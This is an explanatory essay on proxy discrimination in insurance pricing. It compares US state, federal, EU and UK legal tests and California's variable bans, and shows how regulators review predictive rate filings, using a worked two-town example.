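Kevin Cahill of New York, one of the three legislators who voted no, pointed his colleagues to *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020), an Iowa Law Review article on proxy discrimination without intent. Prince and Schwarcz treat proxy discrimination as a subset of disparate impact. Under their definition, a neutral practice that harms a protected group qualifies only if its usefulness comes, "at least in part, from the very fact that it produces a disparate impact".

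In the past, they write, proxy discrimination happened when a firm set out to exclude a group and used something like ZIP code to do so. It can also happen without intent when membership in the group predicts the outcome the firm is trying to predict. If one group has more claims for reasons an insurer does not measure, any variable that tracks membership in that group helps the insurer predict claims, whether or not anyone there has thought about why.

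This definition separates cases that actuarial justification and NCOIL's intent test treat alike. If only town affects losses, group 1 pays more on average, but town would be just as useful to the insurer if the groups were evenly spread across towns, so there is no proxy discrimination. If only group affects losses, town is useful solely as a stand-in for group, so using it is proxy discrimination. In the main example, where both matter, half of the $200 difference comes from the mix of residents, so the definition's phrase "at least in part" makes this proxy discrimination too.

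Prince and Schwarcz's definition is close to the proxy effect but not identical to it. A proxy effect can favor a protected group, or exactly offset a real difference between the towns so that both groups pay the same. Neither case involves a disparate impact, so neither is proxy discrimination under their definition. The phrase "at least in part" sets no minimum, so a stand-in worth a few dollars qualifies just as one worth hundreds does. The definition also applies to a practice as a whole, so it classifies rating by town as proxy discrimination even though town's own $100 is a sound reason to charge more.

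### Colorado's comparison of harm with losses

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 21-169* (2021) uses a test of effects. It forbids insurers to discriminate unfairly in marketing, underwriting, pricing and claims on the basis of characteristics including race, religion, ethnic origin, disability, sex, gender identity and sexual orientation. A second clause extends the ban to external consumer data and to any algorithm or predictive model that uses such data, through rules that the commissioner writes for each type of insurance.

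External consumer data means information that supplements traditional underwriting or indicates lifestyle. The act's examples include credit scores, purchasing habits, home ownership, occupation and "locations", so town could qualify. However, the act requires insurers to test traditional underwriting factors only if they are used in a model that also uses external data. An insurer using a traditional territory table might not have to test town, but it would if it added credit scores to the same model.

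The definition of unfair discrimination has three elements and does not mention intent:

1. The data or model must "have a correlation to" a protected characteristic.
2. Using it must result in "a disproportionately negative outcome" for the protected group.
3. That outcome must exceed the "reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice, including losses and costs for underwriting".

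The two towns meet the first two elements, since town predicts group and group 1 pays about $101 more on average. The third element is difficult to apply because it compares a negative outcome, which is an amount of money, with a correlation, which is a number between −1 and 1. A supervisor has to restate it as a comparison of prices with losses, and there are at least three ways to do that.

| What the supervisor compares | Price difference | Loss difference | Excess |
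|---|---|---|---|
| Prices and losses in the two towns | $200 | $200 | None |
| Average prices and losses of the two groups | $101 | $251 | None |
| Prices in the two towns and the towns' own effect on losses | $200 | $100 | $100 |

The first two readings fit the clause's plain reference to losses. But under the first, any model whose prices match losses passes, so the clause adds little to ordinary rate law. The third gives effect to the word "reasonable" by excluding a correlation that exists only because town helps predict group. However, the definition doesn't require that reading, and the legislature also told the commissioner to consider how the rules would affect insurers' solvency. In 2023, the state's insurance division proposed a testing rule for life insurers that would replace the phrase with a particular statistical comparison.

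The act requires insurers to explain which external data they use and how, maintain a process for detecting unfair discrimination "to the extent practicable", report the results and have an officer attest to the process. It does not require them to collect data on anyone's race. The commissioner must give insurers reasonable time to fix a model, and the documents they submit are confidential and inadmissible in private lawsuits. A policyholder who suspects proxy discrimination therefore depends largely on the commissioner to pursue it.

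### New York's search for an alternative

In July 2024, New York's Department of Financial Services issued Insurance Circular Letter No. 7, which sets out, without a new statute, what it expects of insurers that use external data or AI in underwriting and pricing. Two law firms describe its treatment of proxies differently. Gaul and Potesky (2024) write in *What's In NYDFS Guidance On Use Of AI In Insurance* that insurers should demonstrate that external data do not act as an unlawful proxy for a protected class. Mayer Brown reports in *New York State Department of Financial Services Adopts AI Guidance* (2024) that the department dropped that duty from the final version, and that insurers must instead measure how far the data correlate with protected classes and, if they find a correlation, consider whether a legitimate business necessity requires using the data.

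Both firms agree on the three-step assessment that follows:

1. The insurer checks whether the data or model has a disproportionate adverse effect. If there is no initial evidence of one, it can stop.
2. If there is, the insurer looks for a legitimate and lawful explanation. Without one, it must change the model and start again.
3. With one, it must still search for a less discriminatory method that would reasonably meet its business needs, and repeat the search at least once a year if it finds none.

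The result of the first step depends on which customers the insurer compares. Gaul and Potesky describe a comparison among "similarly situated" customers. If drivers must live in the same town to be similarly situated, the drivers being compared all pay the same price, and the assessment ends there. Mayer Brown's version also covers effects on members of a protected class generally, which would include the $101 difference between the groups. The letter sets no numerical threshold for an adverse effect.

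An insurer that reached the second step could explain the difference by pointing to losses in town B. The third step would then require it to consider an alternative, which actuarial justification never does. For example, the insurer could average its best-estimate prices using the same group shares in both towns, charging $490 in town A and $590 in town B. It would collect the same total and cut the difference between the groups from $101 to about $50. But drivers in town A cost $440 on average, so a competitor could undercut the $490 price and leave the insurer with a larger share of its drivers in town B, where it would lose an average of $50 per driver. Whether this alternative "reasonably" meets the insurer's needs depends largely on whether its competitors have to do the same.

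### Indirect discrimination in the European Union and the United Kingdom

EU Directive 2004/113, on equal treatment of men and women in access to goods and services, bans sex as a factor in individual premiums. It also prohibits indirect discrimination, which occurs when an apparently neutral criterion would put one sex at "a particular disadvantage". The insurer has a defense if the criterion serves a legitimate aim and the means of achieving that aim are "appropriate and necessary". A separate directive from 2000 similarly prohibits indirect discrimination based on race and ethnic origin.

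The European Commission's 2012 guidelines on unisex insurance allow an insurer to use a variable that correlates with sex if it is a true risk factor in its own right. Engine size can therefore affect a car insurance premium, even though men tend to drive more powerful cars. A driver's height or weight should not, since neither helps much to predict driving risk once sex is known. Town would be acceptable under these guidelines if only town affected losses, and unacceptable if only group did. The guidelines classify each variable as a whole and offer little help with one that is partly a risk factor and partly a proxy.

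In the United Kingdom, section 19 of the Equality Act 2010 applies the same idea to race, religion, sex, disability, age and several other characteristics. A "provision, criterion or practice" is indirectly discriminatory if it puts people who share the characteristic at a particular disadvantage and the firm cannot show that it is "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim". The act has exceptions that let insurers use age and, on the basis of reliable information, disability, but no comparable exception for race.

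The UK Supreme Court held in *Essop v Home Office* (2017) that claimants do not need to explain why a practice disadvantages their group. In the two towns, group 1 could therefore establish a disadvantage in every version of the example, even the one where only town matters. The cause of the higher losses would matter when the insurer tried to justify its prices. Matching prices to expected losses is a plausible legitimate aim. In assessing proportionality, a court could consider whether the insurer needed the whole $200, because a pricing method exists that removes the $100 proxy effect. The insurer could answer, as in New York, that removing it would lose customers in town A to competitors.

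### Federal disparate-impact law

The United States has no general federal disparate-impact rule for insurance. The main federal law that can make an insurer liable for the effects of neutral pricing is the Fair Housing Act, which applies to home insurance but not to car or life insurance. In *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the Act allows disparate-impact claims, but that plaintiffs must show that the defendant's policy caused the disparity.

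Under a rule that the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) issued in 2013 and restored in 2023, the plaintiff first has to show that a practice has a discriminatory effect. The defendant then has to show that the practice is necessary for a legitimate interest. The plaintiff can still win by proving that a less discriminatory alternative would serve that interest. If the example of the two towns concerned home insurance, the sequence would resemble New York's, except that the plaintiff would have to find the alternative. A federal judge in Washington rejected the mutual insurers' challenge to the rule in 2023.

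Federal policy has since turned against this kind of liability. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority and told the attorney general to examine whether federal law preempts state disparate-impact rules. That July, Attorney General Pam Bondi advised recipients of federal funds that neutral criteria acting as proxies are unlawful if they are designed or applied with intent to advantage or disadvantage a protected group. This position is much closer to NCOIL's than to Colorado's. In January 2026 HUD proposed to repeal its rule and leave the standard to the courts. These measures weaken public enforcement, but private plaintiffs can still rely on the 2015 ruling, which interprets the Act itself.

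The McCarran-Ferguson Act, the 1945 law that left insurance regulation to the states, gives insurers a further defense. Under it, a general federal statute cannot "invalidate, impair, or supersede" a state's insurance law. In *Ojo v. Farmers Group* (2011), the Texas Supreme Court held that Texas law permits race-neutral credit scoring even if it has a racially disparate impact, which defeated a Fair Housing Act claim. The reach of the Fair Housing Act over insurers therefore depends on how each state defines unfair discrimination.

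In an April 2026 resolution, NCOIL relies on the same 1945 law to oppose a separate executive order that aims to preempt state regulation of AI, and calls the order "constitutionally questionable". An executive order cannot by itself repeal a state statute, so Colorado's act remains in force unless a court or Congress displaces it.

Whether disparate-impact claims improve insurance pricing is disputed. Birnbaum told NCOIL's committee that home insurers challenged under the Fair Housing Act in the 1990s found that the age and value of a house correlated more closely with race than with losses. He said that switching to the condition of the house made their pricing more accurate. Shapo replied that he knew of no record of such a finding, and that settling a lawsuit does not amount to admitting one. NCOIL's minutes contain no data that would resolve the disagreement.

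### Intent, baseline and burden of proof

The table applies the main definitions to three versions of the two towns. It groups effects tests in one row because those of Colorado, New York, the EU, the UK and the Fair Housing Act all combine an unequal effect with some form of justification.

| Definition | Only town affects losses | Only group affects losses | Both affect losses |
|---|---|---|---|
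| Actuarial justification | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful |
| Intentional substitution | Lawful | Lawful unless the insurer meant to disadvantage group 1 | Lawful unless the insurer meant to disadvantage group 1 |
| Usefulness as a stand-in | Not proxy discrimination | Proxy discrimination | Proxy discrimination |
| Unequal effect with a justification | Probably justified | Depends on the baseline | Depends on the baseline |

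**Intent.** Requiring intent protects an insurer whose model finds a proxy that nobody chose, which is how a learned model usually acquires one. It also gives insurers a reason not to test their models, because an insurer that learns its model is using town as a proxy for group, and keeps using it, has created evidence that a plaintiff could use. Even then, knowledge may not be enough. NCOIL's wording requires a purpose of discriminating, and US courts in constitutional cases have long distinguished acting because of an effect from acting in spite of it.

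The baseline is the difference in losses that counts as justifying a difference in price. Under actuarial justification, it is the whole difference in losses between the towns, including the part that comes from who lives there. Prince and Schwarcz's definition depends on whether any of the variable's usefulness comes from that part. Under the effects tests, regulators and courts choose the baseline when they interpret words such as "reasonable", "legitimate" and "proportionate". A supervisor who wants to exclude the part that comes from who lives there needs data on residents' group membership, or an estimate of it.

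**Burden of proof.** Under NCOIL's act, a commissioner who objects to a rate must prove the insurer's purpose. Colorado and New York require insurers to examine their own models, and New York also requires them to look for less discriminatory alternatives. In the EU and the UK, once a claimant establishes facts suggesting discrimination, the burden shifts to the insurer, which must justify its prices. Under the Fair Housing Act, the plaintiff has the burden at the start and again on alternatives. These rules can matter more than the definitions, because the side with the burden loses when neither side can show how much of a price comes from the protected characteristic. That is hard to show because insurers rarely record race and policyholders cannot see the model.

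## Lists of prohibited variables and what follows a ban

Legislators can avoid disputes over intent, baselines and burdens of proof by naming variables. They can ban specific variables or limit insurers to a closed list of permitted ones. Most US states ban a short list of variables that starts with race, religion and national origin, while California has a closed list for car insurance.

Frees and Huang describe the choice of variables as a judgment society makes about values. People object less to a variable they control, such as the type of car they drive, than to race or sex. They may tolerate pricing by age because everyone passes through the same ages. They object more to a variable with a history of prejudice, or to one that could discourage useful behavior. Some US laws, for instance, stop insurers from penalizing victims of domestic violence, because victims might otherwise avoid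 doctors or the police. A legislature can therefore ban a variable that predicts losses very well.

### California's ranked list

Proposition 103 requires car insurers to base prices on these factors, in decreasing order of importance: driving safety record, annual mileage, years of driving experience, and any other factors that the commissioner adopts because they have "a substantial relationship to the risk of loss". The commissioner's optional factors include vehicle type and academic standing. Using a factor without approval is unfair discrimination. The California Code of Regulations' *Use of Rating Factors* also prohibits any factor based "in whole or in part" on race, language, color, religion, national origin, ancestry, age, political affiliation or sexual orientation. Age is on that list even though insurers must use years of driving experience, which is closely correlated with age.

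Ranking the factors required a measure of importance. When the state's appeals court examined the ranking in 2000, it thought that no other statute in the country referred to the "weight" of auto rating factors. The California Code of Regulations' *Factor Weights* now defines it this way:

weight = Σ |Rᵢ − R| × Eᵢ × B, summed over every level i of the factor

Rᵢ is the relativity of level i, R is the average relativity, Eᵢ is the share of vehicles at level i, and B is the base rate. The weight is the average dollar amount by which the factor raises or lowers a price.

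The insurer in the two towns charges $440 in town A and $640 in town B. Both prices are $100 away from the $540 average, so town has a weight of $100. Suppose years of driving experience has a weight of just over $30. Town is an optional factor, so it must weigh less than driving experience. The insurer therefore multiplies each town's distance from the average by 0.3, and the prices become $510 and $570.

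That $60 difference is smaller than the $100 that the towns' own risk justifies. The formula has no term for group membership, so it shrinks the legitimate difference and the proxy effect in the same proportion. The insurer may instead raise the weight of driving experience until it exceeds the weight of town. The $200 difference between the towns then remains, and inexperienced drivers pay more than their losses justify. In *Spanish Speaking Citizens' v. Low*, the appeals court noted complaints that drivers in some areas would subsidize others, but found it unclear who would subsidize whom.

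### Gender and marital status

California let auto insurers use gender as an optional rating factor until January 1, 2019. In its *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2018), the California Department of Insurance argued that gender no longer appeared substantially related to losses. Some insurers found women riskier, while others found similar men riskier, and the effect varied by location. Drivers could also now register as nonbinary, a group too small and varied to support its own rate. The department added that prices should reflect choices within a driver's control.

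Disagreement among insurers about the effect of gender is weaker evidence than it seems. The effect can differ between companies without either being wrong, because they attract different customers and combine gender with other variables, especially driving experience. Gender rating had also benefited some drivers. KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, reported that teenage girls would lose their discounts. Insurance Journal's *California Prohibits Auto Insurers From Considering Gender When Setting Prices* (2019) lists six other states that already barred gender in auto rating: Hawaii, Massachusetts, Michigan, Montana, North Carolina and Pennsylvania.

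Marital status has been an optional factor since 1996. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group whose founder wrote Proposition 103, cites a 2025 test in which GEICO quoted a 50-year-old with a clean record $331.40 for six months if single and $250.40 if married. The group also objects that the surcharge affects 58% of Latino and nearly 60% of Native American Californians. If the share is lower among other drivers, marital status is correlated with ethnicity.

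Unmarried drivers sued, pointing out that the state's general civil rights law, the Unruh Act, has listed marital status as a protected characteristic since 2005 and that Proposition 103 subjects insurers to civil rights law. They did not dispute that marital status predicts losses. The California Court of Appeal ruled against them two to one in *Ison v. Lara* (2026). The Unruh Act confers no right that is "conditioned or limited by law", and the majority held that the 1996 regulation was such a law. The dissenting judge reasoned that Proposition 103 also binds insurers to later amendments of the civil rights laws, so the regulation could not stand.

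Commissioner Ricardo Lara successfully defended the regulation in court. Two months later, he proposed to end the use of marital status, according to Insurance Journal's *California Insurance Commissioner Proposes End to Marital Status Use in Auto Rates* (2026). Lara said that rates should not reflect personal circumstances that have "nothing to do with" behavior behind the wheel. That reasoning is hard to reconcile with the rule that optional factors must bear a substantial relationship to loss. The argument about control is stronger, because it holds even if marital status predicts claims. By mid-November, the California Department of Insurance's *2026 Press Releases* (2026) included the proposal but no final rule.

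### The European ban on pricing by sex

The European Union's 2004 directive on equal treatment banned pricing by sex but let member states exempt insurers where accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. Test-Achats, a Belgian consumer association, challenged Belgium's exemption for life insurance. On March 1, 2011, the EU Court of Justice struck down the exemption in the directive itself, with effect from December 21, 2012. The court objected that an exemption with no end date worked against the directive's own aim of unisex premiums, so it did not need to reject the statistics.

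Insurers then had to forecast the mix of men and women who would buy each product. Suppose a year of life cover costs an insurer $600 for a man and $400 for a woman. A unisex price of $500 breaks even only if half of the buyers are women. If the higher price puts some women off and men become 60% of the buyers, the average cost rises to $520. Gen Re's observation that customers' purchases changed little suggests that life insurers have mostly avoided such a shift.

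### Genetic information

The US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 (GINA) forbids health insurers to use genetic information, or its best-known proxy, family medical history, to set premiums or decide who is eligible. The law's definition of genetic information covers a person's own genetic tests, relatives' tests, and diseases that have appeared in relatives as distant as a first cousin's child. If it covered only test results, an insurer could ask whether an applicant's parent had Huntington's disease and, if so, infer a 50% chance that the applicant had inherited the mutation that causes it.

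GINA's definition excludes the applicant's own diagnosed illness, although the Affordable Care Act now prevents most health insurers from charging more for such illness. GINA also leaves out life, disability and long-term care insurance. In those markets, someone with a bad test result has a reason to buy a lot of cover. The omission also affects genetic research, as Frees and Huang report that people who fear being denied life insurance avoid taking part. Florida extended protection to these three products in 2020, but only for information from genetic testing, so a life insurer there can still ask about a parent's illness.

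### Territory, education and occupation

States seldom ban territory outright because where people drive affects their chance of a crash or theft. The California Code (2023) provides that rate differences between areas are not unfair discrimination, but the ranking rule limits their size. Michigan's 2019 car insurance reform prohibits rating by ZIP code but allows other territories that the state's insurance director approves. A territory drawn along different lines can carry much the same information about residents as a ZIP code.

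Michigan and Massachusetts also bar education and occupation in auto rating. Since 2017, New York has let insurers use them only if they convince the state that the resulting rates are not unfairly discriminatory.

Occupation and education are not approved rating factors in California, but both affected prices through group insurance plans, which Proposition 103 permits. Insurers used these plans to offer discounts to members of selected professions and to college graduates. A survey by the state insurance department found that a quarter of Californians received such discounts, worth between 1.5% and 25.9% depending on the insurer, according to Insurance Journal's *California Proposes Major Change on Auto Insurance Group Discounts* (2019). Consumer Watchdog's *California Moves to Curtail Job and Education-Based Auto Insurance Discrimination* reports that the department also found premiums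 up to 25% higher for less educated drivers in poorer ZIP codes where communities of color predominate. That comparison mixes education, income and place, so it cannot isolate the effect of the discounts. In December 2019 the department proposed rules to restrict the discounts.

### What happens to the other variables

When an insurer refits its model without a banned variable, correlated variables can take over part of its effect, as town did when its $100 difference became $200. How much the other coefficients change depends partly on how the insurer estimated them. A GLM estimates all its relativities together. The California Code of Regulations instead requires insurers to analyze factors one at a time, starting with the three mandatory factors, and to remove the variation that earlier factors have already explained. If the insurer in the two-town example analyzed town first, it would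 find a $200 difference in average losses between the towns even while group was still permitted. A later ban on group would not change that figure, because it already includes the proxy effect. A supervisor who saw no change in the town coefficient after the ban could wrongly conclude that town was not a proxy for group.

California also restricted how insurers could adjust to the gender ban. Each had to file a revised plan by July 1, 2019, keeping the old relativities for every factor that it had not combined with gender. If it had combined gender with other factors, typically driving experience, it had to separate the parts, remove gender and recombine the rest. The plan had to collect the same total premium, and the insurer had to report the price changes it expected. These rules kept weight from shifting to correlated variables immediately, but they governed only that one filing. When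 an insurer next estimated its relativities under the ordinary rules, any factor that it had analyzed after gender could pick up some of gender's effect.

Refitting a model with and without the banned variable directly measures how a ban shifts prices. In *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing*, Boonen, Fan and Quan (2026) did this for gender, using GLMs and boosted trees on two public sets of motor policies, one with 100,000 third-party policies and the other with 17,001 policies and their claims from 2003 and 2004. With gender included, the models predicted higher average costs for men. Removing it raised predictions for women and lowered them for men. In the larger dataset, a ban meant to equalize treatment would have moved women's average price from below men's to above it.

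Boonen and colleagues attribute this reversal to the model's use of age as a stand-in for gender. A more likely explanation is that the women more often had other features that raise the price, which the gender discount had previously outweighed. They also mention that the women included a higher concentration of elderly drivers, which would fit. Using age as a stand-in for gender should push prices the other way. If women cost less to insure than men of the same age, by a similar amount at every age, then ages with many women have lower average losses. A model that picks this up restores part of the discount women lost, and cannot by itself raise their average price above men's.

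The experiment covers only predicted losses. It leaves out competitors, customers switching insurers and insurers' pricing strategies, so it shows how a ban affects a model's predictions but not what drivers paid after a real ban.

### The case for lists and the trouble with large models

A list of prohibited variables is easy to enforce. An insurer knows before it files which variables it can use, and a reviewer can check the rating manual without any statistics. Nobody has to collect data on race or prove what an insurer intended. A list also applies to every competitor, which reduces the risk of adverse selection.

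Banning a variable makes predictions less accurate. In Boonen and colleagues' comparison, the models that used every variable had the smallest errors. A ban also tends to remove the data needed to check whether it worked. Boonen and colleagues note that many EU insurers stopped collecting gender after the unisex rule, and an insurer without that data cannot tell how much its remaining variables reveal about gender.

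These drawbacks are tolerable when a rating plan has fifteen variables and a reviewer can ask about each. With 200 inputs, there are 19,900 pairs, any of which could identify a group that neither input identifies alone. A legislature cannot name every pair, and an insurer barred from using one input can usually reconstruct most of its information from the rest. Many inputs may also enter the rating plan as a single score, so a reviewer has only one name to check.

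California's closed list avoids this problem by excluding most of those inputs, but insurers also lose whatever the inputs would have added to the prediction. The state's weight formula would be hard to apply to them in any case, because it requires one relativity for each level of each factor. In a boosted-tree model, the effect of mileage may depend on the car, the driver's experience and the town, and then mileage has no single set of relativities to weigh.

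A ban can also make the prices from boosted trees erratic. Boonen and colleagues compared the predicted prices of customers with nearly identical permitted features and found particularly large price jumps when the trees were fitted without gender. They attribute the jumps to the trees reconstructing gender from combinations of other variables. Two drivers who differ by a year of age or a few miles of commuting could then pay noticeably different prices, though the insurer's filing would list only permitted variables.

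## What a rate filing must show and how a reviewer reads it

A reviewer can check a rating manual against a list of banned variables without using statistics. To decide whether a permitted variable belongs in the manual, the reviewer needs evidence that it predicts losses, which the insurer must supply in its rate filing. The NAIC's *Regulatory Review of Predictive Models* helps state officials read this evidence when they review car and home insurance models. The NAIC's property and casualty committee adopted the white paper in December 2020, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. It lists questions a reviewer can ask and does not change any state's rate law.

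Suppose the insurer in the two towns now insures 10,000 drivers in each, with the same mix of groups and the same average losses as before. Until now it has charged everyone $540 before expenses. It files a GLM that adds town as a rating variable, with prices of $440 in town A and $640 in town B. Its records do not show which group any driver belongs to.

### What the insurer files

The NAIC sorts the information a reviewer may need into four levels. It suggests that insurers include the first level with the filing, and the second too if they want a quick decision. Reviewers usually ask for the third and fourth only if they have concerns.

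| Level | When a reviewer needs it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | To begin the review | Data sources, treatment of missing values, the variables inside any score |
| 2 | To continue with all but the most basic models | Whether data from other states suit this one, adjustments for large losses |
| 3 | If levels 1 and 2 leave concerns | Treatment of outliers |
| 4 | If serious concerns remain | The data before and after cleaning, a comparison with outside reports |

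The NAIC estimates that an insurer should already have more than half of this information in its internal documents, and that about a quarter would take deeper analysis to produce.

State requirements can be more specific. Under a checklist from the Arizona Department of Insurance and Financial Institutions (2024), insurers must define every variable, state its weight in the premium, and provide the coefficients and p-values in a spreadsheet. They must also list the variables they considered and dropped, and explain how they made those choices.

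The reviewer also looks at how the new prices would change existing customers' premiums, which the NAIC calls premium disruption. Here every driver in town B would pay 18.5% more and every driver in town A 18.5% less. The insurer should be able to explain these changes to the customers affected.

One of the level 1 questions touches on race. If an insurer uses data from an outside source, the NAIC suggests asking what it did to verify that the data were "lacking in obvious correlation to protected classes". Town comes from the insurer's own policy records, so a reviewer may never ask this about it. If one did, the insurer could not calculate the correlation without data on its policyholders' protected classes, and could only give an opinion on whether it was obvious.

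### Reading the statistics

**Significance.** A coefficient is statistically significant if chance alone would seldom produce one so large. Most drivers have no claim in a given year and a few have very expensive ones, so a town's average loss varies from year to year even if nothing about the town changes. If one driver's annual losses have a standard deviation of $3,400, the standard error of the difference between the towns is

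$3,400 × √(1/10,000 + 1/10,000) ≈ $48

The $200 difference is more than four standard errors, and chance would produce a gap that large only about three times in 100,000. With only 1,000 drivers in each town, the standard error would be about $152 and the p-value about 0.19, and a reviewer could reasonably object that the data are too thin. The NAIC warns that GLMs treat their data as fully credible no matter how few there are, so a reviewer has to compare each estimate with its standard error.

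None of this depends on why the towns differ. If only group affected losses, drivers in town B would still cost $100 more on average. That difference is about two standard errors, with a p-value of about 0.04, so town would pass the customary 5% threshold even though it was only a stand-in for group.

**Lift.** A variable can be statistically significant but too weak to matter, so insurers also show how well the model separates low-cost customers from high-cost ones. They typically sort policies by predicted loss, divide them into equal groups and compare the groups' actual losses. With only two prices, there are two groups, and the high-cost group costs 1.45 times as much as the low-cost one ($640 / $440).

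A reviewer also checks whether the new plan improves on the old one. At the flat price of $540, the insurer pays out 81 cents per premium dollar in town A and $1.19 in town B. At the proposed prices it would pay out a dollar per premium dollar in each town, which is good evidence that the new prices match losses better.

An insurer that removes the proxy effect does worse on the same comparison. If it charged $490 in town A and $590 in town B, keeping only the $100 difference that the towns themselves account for, it would pay out 90 cents per dollar of premium in town A and $1.08 in town B. The plan would look less accurate to a reviewer without data on group membership.

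**Held-out data.** An insurer can make almost any model look good on the data used to build it. Suppose it tries 200 variables that have nothing to do with losses. About ten will be significant at the 5% level by luck, and if the insurer files only those ten, the reviewer sees ten apparently sound variables. To guard against this, the insurer sets aside some policies, builds the model on the rest and tests it on the ones set aside. On average, fewer than one of the ten would be significant again in that test.

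Insurers often adjust a model's relativities before using them, so the NAIC wants validation evidence for the rating plan as well as for the model. Testing on held-out drivers is effective at catching patterns that arose by chance, but it doesn't catch a proxy for group membership, because the proxy also predicts losses in the held-out data. If the held-out drivers live in the same two towns as the drivers used to build the model, town will predict losses equally well for both sets.

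If the insurer picks the held-out policies at random from the same years as the data used to build the model, the test cannot show whether the relationship between a rating variable and losses lasts. A reviewer can ask for a test on a later year, or for the coefficient in each year separately. In United Policyholders' *Regulators and the Predictive Modeling Challenge*, Jim Weiss, an actuary at the insurance data firm ISO, says that a model with more parameters can deteriorate faster, which is a reason to keep models small.

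Proxy effects can be stable for years because neighborhoods often change slowly. If group 1's share of the drivers in town B fell from 70% to 50%, the average loss there would fall from $640 to $600. A reviewer would see the town's relativity change but could not tell that a shift in who lives there had caused it.

**Overlap.** A GLM has trouble separating the effects of two variables that carry much of the same information. Actuaries measure this overlap with the variance inflation factor, 1 / (1 − R²), where R² is the share of one variable's variation that the others explain. If driving experience, vehicle type and the other filed variables explained 90% of the variation in town, the factor would be 10. The standard error of the town coefficient would then be roughly $152 instead of $48, as if the insurer had a tenth as many drivers.

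The NAIC also asks reviewers to look for double counting, which can happen if a variable enters the model both directly and inside a score. Both checks compare variables in the filing with each other. The filing does not include group, so neither check can measure how much town overlaps with group.

### The request for an explanation

Arizona also requires a rational explanation of why each variable "would plausibly impact insurance risk". The NAIC similarly suggests asking how the data relate to what the model predicts. For example, an insurer that used murder or theft data to predict wind damage would need to explain the connection. If the variable is town, the insurer could answer that traffic is heavier in town B.

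Insurers have resisted having to show causation. NAMIC, the mutual insurers' trade group, objects in *The State Rating Statutes and Constitutional Policymaking* to a draft of the white paper that asked modelers for their "basic, causal understanding" of how variables relate to risk. NAMIC argues that this requirement and a test for proxies have no basis in rating law, and that regulators cannot create them through a white paper. The August 2020 draft leaves several topics for possible later work, including causation, disparate impact and how to tell whether a variable is a "proxy for a protected class".

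NAMIC is right that the usual rate statute does not require proof of cause. But where an insurer needs approval before it can use a rate, it loses time until the reviewer is satisfied, so it has a reason to answer the reviewer's questions even if no statute requires it to. *Some States Jumping the Gun on Predictive Modeling Review*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, criticizes this effect. It reports that Maine's insurance bureau began demanding details of credit-based models that insurers had not previously disclosed, and that Washington State also changed how it handled filings.

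An explanation is weak evidence if the insurer writes it after seeing the results. Suppose an insurer finds that drivers of old cars have fewer claims. It can say that people drive old cars less. If it had found more claims, it could have blamed worn brakes. A reviewer who asks only for a plausible explanation would accept either one, and so would reject few variables other than absurd ones.

A stricter requirement would have the insurer record the expected direction of each effect before fitting the model. Even then, the insurer could correctly predict that drivers in town B would cost more and attribute the difference to traffic, when the actual reason was the mix of residents.

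### What the actuarial standards require

An actuary who prepares a filing must also follow the profession's standards of practice. Standard No. 12, on risk classification, accepts correlation with losses and does not require proof of cause. The 2023 proposal would add a rational explanation, which resembles what Arizona already asks of insurers.

Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 56, *Modeling*, took effect in October 2020 and covers how actuaries build, choose and use models. Actuaries should consider whether a model suits its intended purpose and whether it fits noise in the data. One way to validate a model is to check its output against held-out data. Actuaries who rely on someone else's model should try to understand its basic operation, main sensitivities and limitations, and should disclose their reliance if they have limited ability to examine it.

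These standards govern the actuary's work and do not limit what a state may ask. The filing for the two towns could meet both, because it is meant to predict losses and does, and town correlates with losses. Neither standard would require the actuary to find out how much of the $200 comes from the mix of residents.

### When a reviewer refuses a variable

A dissatisfied reviewer sends the insurer an objection, and the insurer answers with more data, a better explanation or a revised plan. The revision might merge two territories that have few drivers, or move an uncertain relativity closer to 1.00. An insurer would probably have to drop a discount like the one for vans described earlier, which had a p-value of 0.49.

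A reviewer can refuse a variable if state law bans it, if the insurer fails to show that it is related to losses or expenses, if it counts the same risk twice, or if the insurer declines to reveal how a vendor calculates it. In its best practices, the NAIC also asks reviewers to make sure that variables "do not reflect prohibited characteristics". A reviewer could read that phrase as covering proxies, but the NAIC gives no method for detecting them.

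None of these grounds clearly applies to town. The next table shows what the evidence would look like in the two simpler versions of the example, one where only town affects losses and one where only group does.

| Evidence in the filing | Only town matters | Only group matters |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in average loss | $100 | $100 |
| p-value | About 0.04 | About 0.04 |
| Payout per dollar at a flat price, town A and town B | $0.89 and $1.11 | $0.90 and $1.10 |
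| Predicts losses of held-out drivers | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation offered | Heavier traffic | Heavier traffic |

A careful reviewer would approve both filings, although town is a sound rating variable in one and only a stand-in for group membership in the other. Passing review shows that a variable predicts losses, but it does not rule out a proxy effect, because the filing contains no information that could reveal one.

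### Tree-based models

Much of the evidence above assumes a GLM. A set of boosted trees, for example, has no single coefficient for town that a reviewer could look up. In an update to the white paper's appendix, the NAIC (2024) notes that some of the listed items may not apply to other models, and that not all models generate p-values. The NAIC has added appendices for other model types, including tree-based models.

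The reviewer can examine the model's settings instead, such as the number of trees, how many times each one may split the data, and how strongly each new tree corrects the ones before it. A model with too many trees will fit noise, so the insurer should show that it chose the settings on data it did not use for fitting. Lift and held-out tests work as they do for a GLM, since they use only predictions and actual losses.

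Reviewers can use importance scores and partial dependence plots to see how individual variables affect a model's predictions. Importance scores rank variables by how much they improve the predictions. A partial dependence plot shows how the average predicted price changes as one variable changes and the others keep their actual values.

These plots can miss the combinations of variables that make trees a concern. In the earlier example where address and age of car together identify group 1, the trees set a price of $600 for that group and $400 for everyone else. The average price is $500 for both city and country drivers, so the plot for address is flat. The plot for age of car is flat too. A plot of both variables together would reveal the pattern, but the reviewer would have to know which pair to ask for.

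### Vendor models and scarce reviewers

Insurers often buy scores from outside companies. Suppose the insurer replaces town with a vendor's location score, and the prices stay at $440 and $640. The reviewer now sees one number per address and has to ask what went into it.

The NAIC advises reviewing such a score the same way as the main model. The reviewer should get the vendor's name, the version, the list of variables and their sources, and a contact who can answer technical questions. If the state has already approved the score, the review can be shorter, although the NAIC cautions that earlier approval is no guarantee. Reviewers should be especially cautious about proxy effects, which can differ between states with the mix of customers.

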